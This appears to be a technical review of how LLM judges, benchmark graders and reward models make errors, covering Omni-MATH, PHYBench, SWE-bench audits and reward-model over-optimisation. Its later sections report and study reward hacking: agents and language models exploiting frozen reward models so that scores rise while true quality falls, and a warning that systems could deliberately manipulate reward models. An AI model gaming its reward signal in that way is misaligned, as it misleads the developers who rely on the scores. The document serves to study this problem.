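Gemma was the better model in biology, but using the same judge error rates for both models put it 22 to 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence intervals wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. When the rates were measured separately for each model, the intervals no longer excluded a lead, but they were about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overestimated its lead.

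The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, p + q − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting this number for each model and checking whether it differs between them. That check would have detected the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the differences could have been due to chance. Using the same error rates across models still produced a false lead for Qwen in mathematics.

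The overestimate from PPI++ may come from an unlucky choice of labelled questions. When a judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, which would explain why its biology estimates were similar for both judges.

PPI++ can also do worse than the labels alone when there are very few of them, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from those same labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With the running example's correlation of 0.27, it would need at least 16 labels. With q at 0.17 and p at 0.95, it would need 47. These are rough guides, since labels of "correct" and "incorrect" aren't normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual form of PPI++ tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow.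 Using one half of the labels to set the weight and the other to estimate the score avoids this problem but roughly doubles the number needed.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that standard, few judges would be worth using on models that meet the theorem's condition, since ρ² can't exceed 0.5 there. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding peaked when agreement with people was "almost perfect" by many common measures, probably because a small bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the scores contain little random noise.

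Another approach is to include the judge's error rates in the statistical model, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. The statistical model can also let the rates differ between parts of a test, which could help with a judge that is good at algebra but poor at geometry. But any assumption about the rates still has to hold for the new AI system.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

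The limit of two doesn't apply when the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model, which can happen even if the judge can't do the task itself. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer.

Suppose a judge identifies 99% of both correct and wrong answers, and the model is right 90% of the time. Combining the judge's grades with a set of labels is then as informative as having almost ten times as many labels alone. If the model improves until it is right 99% of the time, the same judge makes the labels as informative as slightly less than twice as many, because it now makes as many mistakes as the model. So an easy-to-check task helps only while checking remains more reliable than the model.

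### Reference answers

A reference answer can make grading easier by giving the judge something to compare with. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked answers from six models. Five of those models then served as judges, and one of their tasks was to choose the correct answer from a pair. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

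| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The questions a judge got wrong are a rough stand-in for those where a better model would surpass it. On those questions, GPT-4o judged poorly by itself but well with a human-written reference. With such references, the much smaller Qwen model could judge better overall than GPT-4o without them. The study didn't test judges on models clearly stronger than themselves, since GPT-4o was also the best of the six models on the finance questions.

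References also take less work than labels in the long run. Experts needed about an hour to write and check each finance question and its answer, but a developer can reuse the answer for every future model. Ground-truth labels apply only to one model's answers.

The reference answers given to a judge have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references supplied with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. In another comparison, deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing their own.

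Judges may also ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were chosen at random, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when they were plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

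This matters for grading stronger models because a weaker judge may treat a correct reference as wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since its replacement references were wrong and some were absurd. A judge that rejects an absurd reference might still accept a correct one that differs from its own answer.

### Specialised evaluators and proof checkers

Dorner and colleagues note that a specialised evaluator could also avoid the limit if it has plenty of training data. *BERT-as-a-Judge*, for example, trains a small model to decide whether an answer matches a reference, even when the wording differs. Such an evaluator doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be much less capable than the model it grades. But it may still lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data, as the judges trained on weak models' answers did.

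Formal proof checkers come closest to removing the problem. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the language's rules. The verdict doesn't depend on which system wrote the proof, how long, strange or persuasive it is, or whether anyone could have found it before. So, barring bugs in the checker, a developer doesn't need a held-out-generator test to know the checker will work on the next model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they wanted answered, because a model could give a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

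## Can the grader, rather than the model, set the ceiling of a benchmark?

A grader can set the ceiling of a benchmark by rejecting correct answers, and the graders of several recent benchmarks rejected many. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% with the benchmark's own grading script and 90.2% after physicists removed faulty questions and replaced the script. On Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, changing the grader moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first among five models.

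### The errors that remain near the top

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate systems that differ in real quality. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found saturation in 29. They use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which is practical but can't show whether models have stopped at 90% because the remaining questions are hard or because the grader rejects correct answers to them.

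When models answer nearly everything correctly, faulty questions and grading errors can still keep their scores below 100%. A question may have a missing figure or a wrong reference answer, or the grader may reject a correct answer to a sound question. Suppose 3% of questions are so faulty that no correct answer can pass, and the grader rejects 5% of correct answers to the rest. A perfect model would then score 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%.

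Such errors are hard to notice while models are weak. Suppose this grader never accepts a wrong answer. If a model is right on 300 of 1,000 questions, the grader rejects about 724 answers, of which 24 (3%) are correct. If a model is right on 980, the grader rejects about 97 answers, of which 77 (79%) are correct. The benchmark has the same faults in both cases, but they account for most of the stronger model's apparent mistakes.

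### Omni-Judge's tests on release

Omni-MATH needed a language model as grader because its answers come in many forms. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*, compared a rule-based script with GPT-4o, which was also given the reference answer. The script rejected 545 of the 2,598 answers by o1-mini that GPT-4o accepted. The team therefore used GPT-4o as the judge and trained a cheaper model, Omni-Judge, to imitate it. Omni-Judge is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. It is given a problem, the reference answer and a model's solution, and checks whether the solution's final answer matches the reference.

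Graduate students marked 100 answers by hand. GPT-4o's grades matched theirs on 98 answers and Omni-Judge's on 86, so Omni-Judge's accuracy on answers like these was probably between 78% and 92%. The answers came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which solved only 26% to 36% of the whole benchmark. Most of the 100 answers were therefore probably wrong, which made this a weak test of whether Omni-Judge could recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

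Gao and colleagues also ran a held-out-generator test on new questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the labels.

| Generator | In Omni-Judge's training data? | Score on Omni-MATH | Omni-Judge's agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | yes | 25.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 33.2% | 90.7% |
| o1-preview | yes | 52.6% | 91.3% |
| o1-mini | yes | 60.5% | 91.8% |
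| Mathstral-7B | no | 19.1% | 95.8% |
| NuminaMath-72B | no | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | no | 36.2% | 93.3% |

Omni-Judge's agreement with GPT-4o averaged 93% on the three unseen models, compared with 90% on the five familiar ones, and it ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4o. But all three unseen models were much weaker than o1-preview and o1-mini, whose answers were in the training data, so the test did not require Omni-Judge to grade a model stronger than those it was trained on. High agreement also means little for a model as weak as Mathstral, because a grader that rejected every Mathstral answer would have matched GPT-4o's verdict on about 81% of them.

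### Two graders, two rankings

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, January 2026) audited both the problems and the grader. A mathematician read all the problem statements twice and edited 647 (14.6%), sometimes to supply missing information and sometimes just to fix formatting. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for a grader that compares final answers. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 had an image in the original competition, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were unusable for other reasons, such as being empty or duplicated. A few had more than one tag.

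Ballon and colleagues then had five models answer the remaining 4,181 problems and graded the answers with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a newer general-purpose model. Both graders had the reference answers.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
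| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Gemini was 3.6 points behind Kimi according to Omni-Judge and 3.1 points ahead according to GPT-5 mini. Gemini also overtook GPT-5 when GPT-5 mini was the grader, though Omni-Judge had scored the two almost equally. For every model, the graders differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. Those problems also separate strong models best, so they are where a benchmark most needs a reliable grader.

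The experts checked the graders' disagreements only on GPT-5's answers, so it is unclear why the gap was so much larger for Gemini than for Kimi. The models may have written their answers in different forms. Some solutions may also have been too long for Omni-Judge, which ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for its instructions, the solution and its verdict together.

### What the 96.4% measures

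The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and found that the problem or its reference answer was faulty in 14. In the rest, they attributed 81 errors (96.4%) to Omni-Judge and 3 to GPT-5 mini.

This is a share only of the answers on which the two graders disagreed. They agreed on the other 3,843, or 92%. If the 100 are typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 7% of GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both graders were wrong. Even an excellent grader can be wrong in most of its disagreements with a better one. If one grader is right 99% of the time, another 99.9%, and their errors are independent, the first will be wrong in 91% of their disagreements.

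Those 338 disagreements changed GPT-5's score by only 1.1 points because they went in both directions. GPT-5 mini accepted about 3,534 answers and Omni-Judge about 3,490, a difference of 44. This means that about 191 of the disputed answers were accepted only by GPT-5 mini and about 147 only by Omni-Judge.

| | GPT-5 mini accepts | GPT-5 mini rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge accepts | 3,343 | 147 | 3,490 |
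| Omni-Judge rejects | 191 | 500 | 691 |
| Total | 3,534 | 647 | 4,181 |

If GPT-5 mini's verdicts were all correct, Omni-Judge accepted about 95% of GPT-5's correct answers and rejected about 77% of its wrong ones. A model that wrote like GPT-5 but never made a mistake would then score about 95%. The ceiling would be lower for a model that wrote like Gemini. Omni-Judge accepted about 3,488 of Gemini's answers and GPT-5 mini accepted about 3,760, so on the same assumption Omni-Judge accepted at most 93% of Gemini's correct answers.

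Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge can't differentiate the models' abilities. That goes a little too far, since both graders put DeepSeek fourth and Claude fifth. The paper's title doesn't quite fit either, because Omni-Judge was never more capable than the best models it graded. It was built on a small Llama model and graded o1-mini from the start. It agreed with GPT-5 mini on 92% of GPT-5's answers, about the same as its 91% agreement with GPT-4o when it was released.

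The tests on release therefore predicted the overall rate of agreement quite well, at least for GPT-5, although the two figures were measured against different graders. But the benchmark came to need more accurate grading. In 2024 the models' scores ranged from 14% to 61%, so a grader could make a fair number of mistakes and still rank them correctly. By 2026 the top three were within a few points of each other, so errors that affected one model more than another could decide their order.

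### How correct answers lost marks

Most of Omni-Judge's errors in the sample were failures to see whether two answers were equivalent. In one case GPT-5's fraction differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified. Another case was much harder and required the grader to recognise that

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ = Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 4, the left side is 20/3 rounded up, or 7, and the right side is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, also 7. Checking one value is easy, but the two mathematicians used a panel of language models to help prove that the formulas always agree. Reference answers usually make grading easier, but here the comparison was itself a mathematical problem. GPT-5 mini got it right.

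A better grader doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. One problem was to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave every pair that satisfies m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). These include the four in the reference and also (9, 2), since 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5's answer was correct and complete, but GPT-5 mini rejected it because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

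Eleven of the 100 sampled disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer. That doesn't show how common such references are in Omni-MATH, because the audit did not check them systematically and would have missed every case where both graders followed a faulty reference and rejected a correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to another benchmark, FrontierMath, that corrected 135 of its research-level mathematics problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Epoch AI had earlier known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and had assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative.

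Some problems cannot be solved as written. For 28 of the 61 Omni-MATH problems that originally had an image, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information needed to solve them. The researchers confirmed that it was right, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, because both graders compared each reply with the reference answer.

Estimation problems caused a similar failure. Under the competition rules, GPT-5's estimate on one problem would have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but the grader marked it wrong because it did not equal the exact answer. On a proof problem, GPT-5 correctly concluded that the claim was true and gave a proof, but was marked wrong because its final answer didn't match the short reference answer. The cleaned set of 4,181 problems leaves out all these types, but they still count in any score reported on the original 4,428.

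### A physics script that hid most of the correct answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the rise on PHYBench from 26.5% to 90.2%. PHYBench's script measured how many edits would turn the model's formula into the reference formula. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The script gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for answering P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, (√6/18)P.

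The experts excluded 13 of the 100 questions as faulty. Even if the model had scored nothing on those 13, excluding them would have raised its score from 26.5% to at most 30.5%. Most of the remaining rise probably comes from replacing the script with a language-model judge, though the researchers also gave the models a new prompt.

The script had also distorted the ranking. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. The corrected scores, in the same order, were 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%, which are too close to rank the models on 87 questions. Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably reflected how the models wrote their formulas more than their ability in physics.

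Ansari and colleagues found less grader error on UGPhysics, whose grader already included a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 83.0% to 92.1%, and 18 of the 22 cases they examined were due to faults in the questions or reference answers. Across UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, they attributed only 4 of 152 cases to the model. These cases are again a selected group, because the experts examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

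### Why the faults appeared late

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and its developers say that many grading errors surface only with capable agents. The best agent scored about 20% when they built the benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that correcting the grading raised one agent's score from 78% to 95%.

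The developers of *CORE-Bench Hard* had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When the three results were identical, the range shrank to a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. One agent also solved some tasks by valid methods that the developers had not foreseen. The developers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one whose data were no longer online. The official leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for this agent, so comparing its 95% with the other agents' automatic scores would be unfair.

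An audit of failures alone can find only the errors that lower scores. The physics experts did not check answers that the grader had accepted, so some of those could be wrong. Coding benchmarks use software tests as the grader, and there is clear evidence that these tests make errors in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently. About 59% of the audited tasks had serious faults, such as a test that required a particular function name that the task description did not mention.

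That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. But the ceiling wasn't fixed, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so its success depended partly on having seen the project's history in training.

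OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If the tests for those tasks rejected every solution, no model could score above about 70%, yet the best model had passed 80.3%. Some tests were too strict, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. A score on such a benchmark can be too low because the grader rejects correct work, too high because it accepts incomplete work, or close to the truth only because the two errors cancel.

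## What happens to a reward model as the model trained on its scores changes?

A reward model usually becomes less reliable as a generator trains on its scores, because the training encourages answers that the reward model overrates. In several experiments since 2018, the reward model's scores kept rising after the generator's true performance had begun to fall. This doesn't happen in every run. In a short experiment reported in 2026, a judge that supplied the rewards stayed accurate throughout. Reward models' benchmark scores are of limited use in predicting which ones will train a generator well.

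### From human comparisons to a trained generator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. This is the starting model.
2. Have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which answer they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict those choices.
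4. Use reinforcement learning to make the generator more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In step 3, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people will choose A. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

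In step 4, developers usually subtract a second penalty that grows as the generator becomes less like the starting model. The reward model learned from the starting model's answers, so the penalty is meant to keep the generator producing answers that the reward model can still score accurately.

A reward model always influences the generator trained on its scores, whereas a translation metric has little influence on the systems it scores unless developers tune them to it. Even a rare error in a reward model can therefore become important. Suppose a reward model ranks answers well but gives too much credit for bulleted lists, and 2% of the starting model's answers contain one. Only about 4% of random pairs will have a list in just one answer, so a test on those answers would barely reveal the fault. But lists earn extra reward, so training makes them more common. Once half the answers contain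 one, the fault affects half of all pairs. A held-out-generator test can't include this later generator, because it doesn't exist until after training on the reward model's scores.

### The Atari experiment of 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from a reward model, which learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons according to the game score, so the researchers knew the true reward exactly. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest as the agent improved.

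They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. It had found loopholes in the frozen model, so its reward from that model rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step.

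Each of these reward models had already trained one agent successfully, which many developers would take as good evidence that it worked. The second agent presumably tried things that the first had not. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If the annotator kept comparing the agent's behavior during training, they could rate an exploit poorly soon after the agent began to use it, though performance still dipped temporarily in some runs.

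### A formula for over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a generator on a reward model's scores beyond the point where the generator's true quality improves. Measuring it requires many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a generator against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the generator's answers.

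They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the starting model's by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of

log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model).

For best-of-n this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formulas use its square root, d. If R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, then

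best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α measures how much true reward the generator gains as it moves away from the starting model, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both must be fitted to data, and they differ between the two formulas. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

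True reward peaks at the distance d where its slope is zero, so optimization should stop there. For best-of-n, this distance is α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5, returns to zero when d is 12.2, and is −1.25 when d is 15.

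Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not beyond a certain length. Random error in the scores can't explain such a fall, because it makes the true gain smaller without reversing it. If a score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose noise happened to raise their score. When the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of any gain in score is real on average, so more optimisation still helps.

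One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the simulated true reward scored 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the true reward scored −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which the true reward scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the trend holds only on average over many questions, and the "true" reward is itself a model that scores some answers oddly.

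The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More training data generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping earlier, and didn't raise the true reward at a given distance.

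The researchers also tested whether a stronger generator exploits a reward model more. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. But its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was almost the same. This is some reassurance about stronger generators, though the test covered only two sizes. The researchers warn that the formulas may break down for systems that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

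The formula also gives a rough estimate of the value of collecting fresh labels. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the invented example, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to 3.04. The formula can't hold for a very large number of stages, k, because it would imply unlimited reward.

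### What later work confirmed and revised

Some training methods train the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. The paper measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so this is again a simulation of human judgement. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

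*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a reward model can be accurate over most of its range and fail at the highest scores. Its scores tracked quality, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the unmodified scores, it exploited the reward model from about step 1,600 to step 2,500, and then the reward collapsed. Limiting the effect of very high scores kept training steady. Doing the same for Qwen3-4B made little difference, which suggests that the risk also depends on the model being trained.

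Some developers now guard against the problem. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, subtracts a penalty for length and records the reward on a separate set of prompts every five steps. This second check could reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but not a kind of answer that the reward model overrates everywhere, because the same reward model scores both sets.

### Why unlimited data may not help

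Ackermann and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to fitting the reward model to the starting model's answers. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for those answers. That approximation may be poor for the answers the starting model writes later, as it trains on the reward model's scores, and more data on its original answers won't improve it.

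Suppose that an answer's true quality depends only on its length and equals 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 200 words. Suppose also that the reward model can only fit a straight line, and that the generator's answers are at first spread evenly from 0 to 100 words. The best line rises by 3 points per hundred words, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. The generator therefore learns to write longer answers. By the time they are 300 to 400 words long, true quality falls by an average of 3 points per hundred words, while the reward model's score still rises by 3. The best line for these longer answers would slope downwards, but the reward model could not learn this from the original data.

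The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons, much as retraining on newer answers helped the judges of mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one that reuses the old labels. At intervals they retrain the reward model and give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current generator would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

(probability of both answers under the current generator) / (probability of both under the starting model).

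If the generator is now three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. The method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the latest generator instead of the starting model.

They tested the method using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward. The table shows how often this model preferred the generator's output to a reference answer.

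| Generator and task | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
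| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six settings, though only the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments, retraining twice raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

However, much of the improvement seems to come from changing the penalty. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and changing only the penalty reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. So the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the largest gain, and the rest is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

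The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary widely enough to make training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. Even a pair that had become 10⁴⁰ times less likely would keep about 91% of its weight. The theory explains well why a reward model goes out of date, but these experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting fixes the problem. Reweighting also can't help if the starting model never wrote the kind of answer that the generator now produces, because the old comparisons include no judgements of such answers.

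### A judge that stayed accurate

The best contrary evidence comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using a judge with about 26 billion parameters, built by their own company. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without a reference answer, and gives the probability that the answer is correct, which is used as the reward. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They calibrated this judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it.

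At each of 100 training steps, the generator wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. Training encouraged the answers that scored above the average of their group of eight. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.956. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct, with no sign of growing inflation. Training on the judge's scores raised the generator's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

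The judge passed a held-out-generator test under real training pressure, which few evaluators have faced. This result shows that exploitation isn't inevitable. But the judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the generator, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a judge can grade a model stronger than itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak model.

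The optimization pressure was also light. The run lasted only 100 steps, whereas Llama 3.1 8B began to exploit its reward model after about 1,600, though steps in different experiments aren't the same size. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so those groups gave the generator almost no useful training signal. A second judge, built on the same language model but without the special training, was less well calibrated, and its average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 too low. It didn't break down either, and the generator trained on it reached 75.5%, so the run may have been too gentle to show whether calibration prevents exploitation.

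The AUROC of 0.956 also makes the judge's task look easier than it was. It is calculated across answers to different problems, so a judge can score well partly by recognising which problems are easy. Training instead depends on how the judge ranks answers to the same problem. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time. That is far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but in many cases training still favoured a wrong answer most.

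A second experiment used only the 1,758 problems that the generator mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and its AUROC fell to 0.89. Its calibration had not carried over to harder problems. The generator wasn't learning to exploit the judge, since the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10%. Developers will also want harder problems to train stronger models, so they would probably need to recalibrate the judge even if no generator exploited it. All these results come from one run per reward and only from mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong. In open-ended tasks such as giving advice, a model has more ways to make an answer look better without improving it.

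### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Testing every reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers often choose one by its score on a fixed benchmark. A typical benchmark has better and worse answers from existing models to each prompt, and measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, became a poor guide to training results as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

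*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, was good at predicting one thing, how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, written by 20 models and some humans. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87.

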